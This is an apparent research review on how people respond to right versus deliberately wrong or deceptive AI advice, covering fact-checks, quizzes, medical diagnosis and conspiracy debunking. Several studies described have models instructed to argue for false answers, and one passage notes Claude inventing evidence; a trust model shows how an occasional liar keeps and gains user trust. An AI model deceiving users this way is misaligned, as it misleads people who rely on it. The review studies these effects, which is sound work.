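*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's wrong verdicts appear to have had more influence than its right ones. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. They saw the headlines alone, with ChatGPT's assessment, with the option to view it, or with a fact-check written by people.

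ChatGPT was very cautious about true headlines:

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false fell by 12.75 points, while its correct verdicts had no significant effect on belief. Taken at face value, these results are good evidence that people follow an AI more readily when it is wrong.

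The human fact-checks suggest another explanation, which is that people's beliefs about true headlines had more room to change. These fact-checks raised discernment by about 18 points, and nearly 16 of those came from stronger belief in true headlines. They hardly changed belief in false headlines, probably because few people believed those to begin with. ChatGPT gave 18 of its 21 correct verdicts on false headlines, so its accurate information had little to correct, and its errors were on true headlines.

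The result for wrong verdicts also depends on only four headlines. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment can't show whether people accept that kind of error as readily.

The "unsure" replies also raised belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT couldn't settle, by about 9 points. ChatGPT often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information about it, and some readers may have taken "possible" as a partial yes. Combined with the four wrong verdicts, this would lower discernment across all 40 headlines by about 3.5 points. The observed fall was 4.5 points and wasn't statistically significant.

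### Obscure facts, with and without reasons

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest test of what reasons add. The researchers took 12 yes-or-no or two-choice questions from children's books of surprising facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they don't). In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered each question correctly. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, so the explanations for wrong answers were deceptive.

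In the preregistered main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions each. They saw a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

| What the AI provided | Accuracy when it was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
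| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, honest reasons added 11 points to the effect of a right answer, and deceptive reasons added 4.6 points to the effect of a wrong one. Honest reasons added more on every measure, including log-odds (0.56 against 0.29). But the difference could be due to chance, and so could the 4.6 points, which are only about 1.4 times their standard error.

Kim and colleagues report that explanations helped more when the answer was right, with a highly significant interaction between explanations and correctness. That interaction isn't a test of whether deceptive reasons by themselves made people less accurate.

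People started out wrong on these questions, which were much harder than those in most of the deception experiments. When given answers without reasons, they followed 78% of the wrong answers and only 67% of the right ones, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the questions they chose. The main experiment had no unaided group, but the midpoint between accuracy with honest explanations and accuracy with deceptive ones was 47.7%. If people would have scored less than that unaided, which seems likely given the pilot, honest explanations moved them further than deceptive ones.

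People judged honest and deceptive explanations to be about equally good justifications, rating them an average of 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also made people more confident, whether or not the answer was right, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Unlike reasons, sources made people more accurate after wrong answers as well as right ones, though not always by a significant amount. They helped less after wrong answers if there was also an explanation. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Those who did were right more often, but people who check sources may be more careful in general. The links also led to real and relevant pages, which chatbots don't always provide.

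Three of the 12 deceptive explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30% of the time after these explanations, compared with 17% after the consistent ones. Since the contradictions were accidental and involved only three questions, other features of those questions could explain some of the difference.

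### Planted errors in medicine

In medicine, an early test of wrong advice used images instead of written reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed case descriptions to clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. The AI's predictions came from either an ordinary model or a systematically biased one. Clinicians saw the predictions either alone or with images showing what had influenced the model.

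Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model and its explanations than when working unaided, but 11.3 points less accurate with the biased model's predictions. The biased model's explanations should have exposed its bias. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

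The biased advice did more than twice as much harm as the ordinary advice did good. An ordinary model also makes mistakes, which reduce its benefit, so this isn't quite a comparison of wrong advice with right advice. Clinicians who could already diagnose most of the cases would also have had less to gain from right advice than to lose from wrong advice.

Doctors also do worse when a language model gives them faulty advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial in which physicians could consult GPT-4o about fictitious patients. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT,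 and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial shows that training and free choice don't fully protect doctors from wrong advice. But it compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping. It also couldn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's reasons from the effect of its conclusions.

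A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's typical accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which combined the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may have helped them reject bad advice, accept good advice or both, but the single score doesn't separate these effects.

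A wrong suggestion can badly mislead specialists even when it comes without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

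| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy after right suggestions | Accuracy after wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, even though the suggestion was only a category. Without a score for radiologists working unaided, the figures can't show whether right or wrong suggestions influenced them more.

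### Written reasons for laypeople and doctors

The most direct comparison of laypeople with doctors is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI diagnosis of skin conditions with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence score, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a language model's plain-language explanation.

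Of these versions, the written explanations changed laypeople's accuracy most in both directions. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that accuracy improved by about 13% when the AI was right and declined by about 21% when it was wrong. Written reasons do seem to add to the effect of a wrong diagnosis here, at least for people without medical training.

The larger decline doesn't show that the wrong explanations were better arguments. If the figures are percentage points and laypeople would have diagnosed 62% of cases correctly unaided, right advice corrected 13 of every 38 wrong answers and wrong advice spoiled 21 of every 62 right ones, about a third in each case. By this measure, right advice had the stronger effect if laypeople's unaided accuracy was above 62%, and wrong advice did if it was below.

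Doctors' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students followed wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But doctors were less resistant to wrong advice if they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own, especially if it came with a written explanation.

If this order effect carries over to other tasks, the MIT experiment, in which people rated each headline first, may have understated how much an AI can influence people who haven't yet formed an opinion.

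Detailed reasons may be useful to specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's mistakes were real errors, not ones planted by the researchers.

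Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working unaided and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot and correct errors.

The rates at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses don't really support this conclusion. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, while those who saw little explanation followed 25% or 31%, depending on whether that explanation contained errors. Detailed reasons therefore didn't clearly make wrong advice more persuasive or easier to reject.

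Part of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a brief answer, a difference worth up to 5 points of accuracy. The advantage of detailed reasoning remained after Spitzer and colleagues controlled for the correctness of the diagnosis and the explanation (p = 0.016), but it was not significant on the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong.

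When the first diagnosis in the list of five was wrong, radiologists still followed it 63% to 80% of the time, even though the list should have encouraged them to consider alternatives. The format may not explain all of this, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for step-by-step reasoning, and some errors may have been easier to believe than others.

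Other studies of specialists report only overall accuracy, so they don't show what explanations did when the AI was wrong. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations added, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with heatmaps added, but the gain from heatmaps wasn't statistically significant.

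None of these experiments tested lawyers, programmers or mathematicians at work. Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing legal reasoning, using law-school admission questions, and found that explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues included legal and mathematical questions in a preliminary study, but it had 16 participants and was designed to find out what made them trust ChatGPT.

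### Results by domain

The percentages are accuracy, and the changes are in points compared with working unaided unless the table says otherwise.

| Task | Unaided | Right advice | Wrong advice | What reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, public (Si and colleagues) | 61% where the AI was right, 49% where it was wrong | 87% | 35% | Not tested separately from the verdict |
| Political headlines, public (DeVerna and colleagues) | – | No significant change in belief | Belief in true headlines down 13 | Not tested separately from the verdict |
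| Obscure facts, public (Kim and colleagues) | Below 50% on each question in a pilot | 78% | 17% | 11 points more accurate when right, 5 less when wrong |
| Skin conditions, public (Xu and colleagues) | – | About +13 | About −21 | Written reasons had the largest effect in both directions |
| Skin conditions, primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | – | – | About the same as unaided | More deference if they came before the doctor's own judgment |
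| Hospital diagnosis, clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | – | +4 from an ordinary model | −11 | Images didn't undo the harm |
| Mammograms, radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | – | 80% to 82% | 20% to 46% | No reasons given |
| Radiology cases, radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | – | – | About 30% followed with detailed reasons | 7 points more accurate overall |

### What might explain the differences

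*Unaided accuracy* fits the pattern best. Right advice had the larger effect on the Wikipedia claims and probably on the obscure facts, where people started near or below 50%. Wrong advice had the larger effect on political headlines and in hospital diagnosis, where people were probably more accurate to begin with. Readers who gave right and wrong advice equal weight would produce this pattern.

This is still partly conjecture, because the tasks differ in many other ways and none of these researchers varied unaided accuracy alone. The closest test is the quiz experiment, where Claude's truthful persuasion took the lead once Liu and colleagues removed the easiest questions.

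*Ease of checking* has better experimental support. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied it directly in their mazes, and Kim and colleagues assigned sources at random. When answers came without explanations, adding sources reduced the share of people who accepted a wrong answer from 78% to 68%. The hospital study shows a limit, because clinicians didn't benefit from images that displayed the model's error. They may not have looked closely, or may not have known how to judge the prediction's reliability from a highlighted area, but nobody has tested which.

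Expertise also seems to protect people from wrong advice. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so this evidence comes from comparing existing groups, but the findings are similar for skin conditions and mammograms. Doctors presumably start out more accurate than laypeople, so their accuracy had further to fall, yet it fell less. Differences in starting accuracy therefore can't easily explain the result.

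Some of this protection may come from a general reluctance to take advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Doctors who ignore an AI's mistakes are better judges of its explanations only if they also accept its good advice.

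*Personal stake* is the least tested explanation. A larger bonus made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in the maze study, but the doctors in these experiments were diagnosing written cases or old scans, so their mistakes harmed nobody. With a real patient, a doctor might check an AI's reasons more carefully, or might be more afraid of wrongly overruling it.

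## Repeated decisions with an adviser that sometimes deceives

People usually use a chatbot more than once. If they find out that it has misled them, they can discount what it tells them next, so repeated use might protect them in a way that a one-off experiment can't show. But this only works if they discover the deception. Someone who accepts the false claim that flight recorders are black, and never hears otherwise, has no reason to trust the chatbot less and may even trust it more.

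### A small model of trust

Suppose a user starts out trusting an adviser as if it had been right on eight of ten earlier occasions, and updates that trust only after learning whether a piece of advice was true:

trust = (8 + advice confirmed true) / (10 + advice checked)

One adviser lies half the time, and the user eventually checks everything it says. The other lies once in ten, and the user checks a random quarter of its advice. If lies and checks come at exactly their average rates, trust develops like this:

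| Pieces of advice so far | Lies half the time, always checked | Lies once in ten, a quarter checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 82% |
| 40 | 56% | 85% |
| 100 | 53% | 87% |

The user learns to distrust the frequent liar, but their trust in the occasional liar grows, which is reasonable because that adviser is right 90% of the time. More checking would only make that trust grow faster, reaching 88% after 40 pieces of advice if the user checked them all. Checks protect people from an occasional liar mainly by catching a particular lie before they act on it.

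Now suppose the user accepts advice with a probability equal to their trust, and checks it too late to undo the decision. Over 40 pieces of advice, about 62% of the frequent liar's 20 lies succeed, compared with about 83% of the occasional liar's four. The frequent liar still does nearly four times as much damage overall because it lies more often.

The model counts only the advice that the user checks, which is a generous assumption about the user. Someone who assumes that any advice not exposed as a lie was good would see one lie and 39 apparent truths from the occasional liar, and their trust would reach 94%, more than the adviser deserves.

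### Order effects in the quiz

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is another version of the quiz paper by Liu and colleagues. It tested whether compliance changed over the ten questions. About half the advice was deceptive, so the persuader resembled the frequent liar in the model.

On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by about 0.8 points per question. If these trends held, Claude's lead would be about 4 points by the tenth question and DeepSeek's would be gone. The next table splits the changes by the kind of advice.

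| Persuader | Change per question, deceptive advice | Change per question, truthful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −1.58 points | −0.45 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek | −1.29 points | −0.43 points (not significant) |
| Human | −0.03 points (not significant) | +0.24 points (not significant) |

Players don't seem to have learned the right answers while they were playing. Schoenegger and colleagues describe no feedback after each question, and they revealed the answers to the factual questions only in a debriefing at the end. Any distrust must therefore have come from what players already knew or from the conversations.

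Many players did know enough to catch a lie. Schoenegger and colleagues looked at cases in which a player remained at least 80% confident in the right answer after the persuader had argued for the wrong one. After these cases, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek. It hardly changed with human persuaders (60.0% to 59.1%).

This looks like learning, but the comparison may be biased. If the earlier figure covers only the questions before the first confident resistance, it leaves out an answer that would have lowered it, so compliance could appear to drop even if trust never changed. The same bias would affect the figures for human persuaders, which show no drop, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

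The language models may also have become worse at lying. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI advisers assigned a false answer abandoned it in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth conversations. Part of that rise came from the design, which put some especially hard cases at the end, but the researchers also suggest that models follow instructions less well as a conversation grows longer. Claude also kept the whole quiz in its context. If it conceded more often on later questions, deceptive compliance would fall even if players trusted it as much as before.

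Players may also have tired of Claude's repetitive style. An AI model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive features, such as recurring turns of phrase, in each of Claude's conversations and 3.1 in each human one. Believing that their partner was an AI doesn't seem to have been enough to make players follow deceptive advice less often over time. Those who mistook a human partner for an AI showed no significant decline in compliance with such advice, although the groups were small.

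Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that players grew more resistant to deceptive arguments in particular, but this is less certain than it looks in the table. On the fitted trend, compliance with Claude's deceptive advice fell from about 53% to 39% over the quiz, and compliance with its truthful advice fell from about 91% to 87%. In log-odds, those are falls of about 0.6 and 0.4, close enough that the difference could be chance. A general loss of trust would produce much the same pattern, because almost everyone accepted the truthful advice and a small loss of trust would change few of those answers.

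### Track records with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* directly tests whether people need to learn the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, which argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. It always argued against the student's own answer on the fifth. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

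The second experiment left out that feedback. The third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how often the adviser changed people's minds on the last question.

| Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the student's least confident answers | Yes | 95% | 61% |
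| One of the student's least confident answers | No | 90% | 89% |
| The student's most confident correct answer | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The student's most confident correct answer | No | 38% | 48% |

People relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times when they received feedback, but the adviser's record made no significant difference when they didn't. This is good evidence for the model's assumption that people learn about an adviser mainly from outcomes they can verify.

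People seem to learn faster than the users in the model. After four outcomes, trust in the model is 86% for the adviser that was always right and 57% for the one that was always wrong. The observed gaps are larger in log-odds, and the model would fit them better if initial trust counted for four to six earlier occasions instead of ten. This comparison is only rough, because changing someone's mind isn't the same as being trusted.

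Even so, 61% is a high success rate for an adviser that has just been wrong four times in a row. Students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 but still tended to follow it when they had little idea of the answer.

The third experiment also gave some students a bare hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but when students got feedback, the adviser's record affected hints too (they succeeded 25% of the time after a perfect record and 6% after a very poor one). This effect did not differ significantly in size from the effect on conversations, which suggests that people mostly learned how far to trust the source and didn't need to hear its reasons to do so.

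The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. After four correct answers, GPT-5 changed people's minds on the last question 90% of the time, compared with 55% after a mixed record. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference wasn't significant. This fits the quiz, where human persuaders didn't lose influence.

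The model can explain part of this. An adviser that starts with 50% trust and is right half the time stays at 50%, so human advisers may have had less trust to lose. But the model also predicts that four correct answers would raise trust in human advisers to 64%, and no such rise occurred. The researchers suggest that people who didn't understand the topic gave poor explanations even for correct answers, which offset the trust those answers would have earned.

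Compliance fell in the quiz although players never learned the answers, but the experiments that gave students no feedback were too small to detect a similar decline. At one point per question, it would come to only about four points over four questions. Quiz players could also more easily test the adviser against what they knew. Those working alone got 70% of the questions right, whereas the students averaged 49% on theirs, and even when students in these experiments were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time.

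### Rejecting a claim but still trusting its source

On the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback were persuaded less often by false arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their minds 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. Yet on the last question, they trusted the adviser that had always been wrong as much as the one that had always been right. They seem to have been sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

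Hints alone gave right answers no such advantage (25%, versus 32% for wrong answers). The conversation must have helped, perhaps because a false position is harder to defend when someone asks questions.

These experiments also compare honest and deceptive persuasion more fairly than the quiz does, because the adviser disagreed with the person in both cases. The researchers pooled 677 such conversations with language models, keeping only those where an adviser's past record couldn't favour either side. True arguments succeeded 81% of the time and false ones 71%. The gap was only about one point when people started at 50% confidence and about 17 points when they started at 90%, mainly because people who were confident in a correct answer were hard to dissuade.

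These results don't suggest that lies have an inherent advantage in persuading people. But the truth has almost no advantage with people who are unsure, and they are the most likely to ask for advice.

### Losing and regaining trust

In most studies of trust over many decisions, participants learn how the AI did each time. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users make a decision, revise it after seeing the AI's advice, learn whether the AI was right, and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. This feedback makes it easy to measure how trust changes after an error, but chatbot users often don't get it. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) also used repeated decisions, in legal cases. Earlier, Yin and colleagues found that people rely more on a system when they are told it is more accurate.

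*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five badly calibrated predictions, especially confident but wrong ones, noticeably reduced people's trust in the AI. The loss persisted over later interactions and made people and the AI less effective together.

The simple model shows the same pattern, so this need not be a grudge. One exposed lie lowers trust from 80% to 73%, while one confirmed truth raises it only to 82%, because a user who expects good advice learns more from bad advice. After one exposed lie, it takes four confirmed truths to bring trust back to 80%. After five, trust is at 53% and recovery takes 20.

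In *When AI Persuades* (2026), users did a series of tasks with an AI adviser whose explanations were sometimes deliberately misleading. Average trust fell slightly over the series. Users' trust on the next task tended to be lower after a longer run of misleading explanations that they had detected (a correlation of −0.28) and higher after a longer run of correct explanations (0.32). The first correlation doesn't prove that detection caused the distrust, because users who were suspicious from the start may have detected more of the misleading explanations. The second is consistent with trust recovering when the AI gives correct explanations.

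### Distrust of honest advice

Distrust protects people only if they apply it to the lies. In the model, the user has a single level of trust and can't tell lies from honest answers, so they apply it to both. Suppose the user catches the occasional liar once and becomes seven percentage points less likely to accept whatever it says next. That adviser gives nine honest answers for every lie, so for each additional lie the user rejects, they also reject nine more honest answers. With the frequent liar, they reject only one more honest answer for each additional lie.

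The quiz results hint at this spill-over. Compliance with truthful advice fell by almost the same amount for Claude and DeepSeek, though neither decline was statistically significant. Combining them gives a loss of about 0.44 points per question, a little over two standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.03). This is weak evidence because the combined test wasn't planned, but the separate nonsignificant results don't show that there was no effect.

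The first experiment with track records comes closer to a direct test, because the advice on the last question was true for about half the students. Its published figures can be used to estimate how often true and false advice succeeded after each kind of record.

| Adviser's record, with feedback | True advice on the last question | False advice on the last question |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 96% |
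| Right half the time | 87% | 71% |
| Always wrong | 40% to 50% | About 75% |

When the adviser had always been wrong, true advice lost about half its effect, a larger loss than for false advice. Learned distrust therefore seems able to lower the value of true explanations, at least in this extreme case. When the adviser had been right half the time, the loss was mostly on false advice, which is what one would want. The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that people can follow a simple rule when an adviser is always wrong but have to think about each argument when it is right half the time.

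I would not lean on the exact percentages, which come from fewer than 25 people in each cell.

The groups differed significantly in how far their confidence moved (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02), but not in how often they changed their answers. The two confidence tests were among 22 preregistered tests.

It is reasonable to reject advice from an adviser that sometimes deceives, even when the advice turns out to be true. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is right half the time is no help unless people can judge its arguments on their merits, and one that has always been wrong gives them good reason to pick the other answer. Rejecting advice hurts people whose adviser is mostly honest, or has improved since they caught it deceiving them.

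Distrust can be limited to one topic. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* also found that when the AI was badly calibrated on one type of input, people lowered their trust for that type. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a news event could become wary of its news and still accept its explanation of a physics problem. In the model, this person keeps a separate count for each topic. They don't discount honest advice on other topics, but they have to catch lies on each topic before they learn to distrust the chatbot there.

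Whether distrust should spread across topics depends on why the advice was wrong. An error about Scrabble scores is weak evidence about a model's medical knowledge, but a deliberate lie about them would be a reason to doubt its advice on every topic. People in the track-record experiments couldn't tell the two apart. After using an adviser that had followed instructions to be wrong every time, students rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

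## How long the belief change lasts

Researchers measured almost all the effects described so far within minutes of the AI's message. Even if honest and deceptive explanations have equal effects that day, the effects could be very different a month later. The best evidence of lasting change comes from experiments in which the AI argued for the truth.

### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

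Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The model summarized this in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone who rated it below 50.

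About 60% of the remaining participants were randomly assigned to three rounds of conversation in which the AI tried to refute the theory, starting from the person's own evidence. The others talked with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters or whether dogs are better than cats. Conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
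|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief beyond the control group's | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Fall as a share of starting belief | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| The same share in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Going by the percentages, people in the first experiment started at about 82 and ended at about 65, so on average they still leaned towards believing the theory. Only 27% fell below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the needs that drew people to these theories remain. He compares conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry.

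If those needs were strong enough, the belief should gradually return. Costello and colleagues contacted people from the first experiment again after 10 days, when 631 replied, and after two months, when 529 did. Belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way, so an average rebound of more than a seventh of the original effect is unlikely.

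Dropout may weaken this result. When the researchers assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. But about 32% missed the two-month survey. If all of them had reverted completely, an effect of roughly 11 points would remain (0.68 × 16.8).

The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories the AI hadn't discussed. Belief in the ones people had accepted at the start fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the control group. The 6.1-point difference was still 5.3 points two months later. A control group is needed because people chosen for their high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time, as happened here.

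A professional fact-checker judged 128 of the AI's claims, taken from conversations representing the 11 main types of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 "true" and one "misleading". That is a small sample from thousands of conversations, but it suggests that these explanations were honest in their details as well as their conclusions. The later experiments allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence, so its explanations there may not have been honest in their details, even when it argued against a conspiracy theory.

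### Errors in the published data

In 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of a problem while the editors investigate. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

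The accepted manuscript gives samples of 774 and 1,553, a total of 2,327, but the abstract mentions 2,190 believers. The researchers posted a corrected version of their dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, on 29 September 2026. The samples are now 748 and 1,346, and 2,044 people have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months.

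This is reassuring, but it is the researchers' own reanalysis, and the journal does not appear to have published a formal correction as of early October 2026. The figures above come from the original analysis, so they may change slightly, but only a much larger error would eliminate an effect of 12 to 17 points.

Replications matter more here than the exact value of an estimate. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from another separate group, based in the Netherlands and Germany. Members of the original team also found the effect with antisemitic theories in *Short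 Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues). These studies support the immediate effect. The two-month result has less support because the second of the 2024 experiments had no follow-up.

The effect was smaller for theories about recent events. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans, one just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and one after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with a chatbot lowered belief by about seven points compared with a control group.

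When there was a second attempt on Trump's life two months after the first, the researchers surveyed the earlier participants again. People who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new attempt would be hidden from the public. An effect that carries over to new events would be more useful than one that lasts only for the original theory, but a similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

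### What makes the conversations work

Costello and colleagues think the AI succeeded because it could answer each person's particular evidence. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and a general rebuttal may not address the detail that convinced them. *Just the facts* reports a later experiment with 1,297 people, which varied features of the conversation across eight versions. The effect survived most of these changes.

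People's own accounts support the same conclusion. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* quotes a preprint in which participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. Self-reports are weak evidence for this, since most people prefer to think that reason and evidence changed their minds.

However, a list of facts is much less effective than a conversation. In the experiments on recent events, some participants read a sheet of 15 cited facts, and New Atlas reports that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective. If the chatbot's effect was about seven points, the sheet's was between one and one and a half. The chatbot could answer objections, and when little evidence was available it warned people against jumping to conclusions. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection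 tasks* reports that believers also held their beliefs less strongly after using a chatbot that asked them to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, so counter-evidence may not be the only thing that works.

Who delivers the argument seems to matter less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when people thought their partner was human. Ballot and colleagues go further and conclude that health chatbots work even though people know they are talking to an AI. This would fit the 2024 experiments, in which people with more trust in AI changed their minds more, but even those with minimal trust changed them somewhat.

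These findings about honest explanations give little reassurance about deceptive ones. People may be responding to specific evidence that answers their objections, and a chatbot can invent such evidence, as Claude did when a quiz player asked for documents about Luther's name. If so, an honest source would have no special advantage unless people could check the evidence.

### Why this doesn't show that truth wins

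The 2024 experiments are the best counterexample to the idea that people only move towards falsehoods. Honest explanations changed confidently held beliefs, including by 5.8 points among people who considered the belief extremely important to their view of the world. But no group heard an AI argue *for* their theory, so the experiments can't be used to compare honest explanations with deceptive ones. Costello and colleagues call whether true or false persuasion is stronger a key open question.

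A deceptive group would also have been at a disadvantage. These people started out wrong, with about 82 points of room to fall and only 18 to rise. The honest case took them from about 82 to 65, which divides their odds of believing the theory by about 2.6. Suppose another group had heard an equally strong deceptive case, one that multiplied their odds by 2.6. Their belief would have risen to about 92:

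0.824/0.176 × 2.6 ≈ 12.2, and 12.2/13.2 ≈ 0.92

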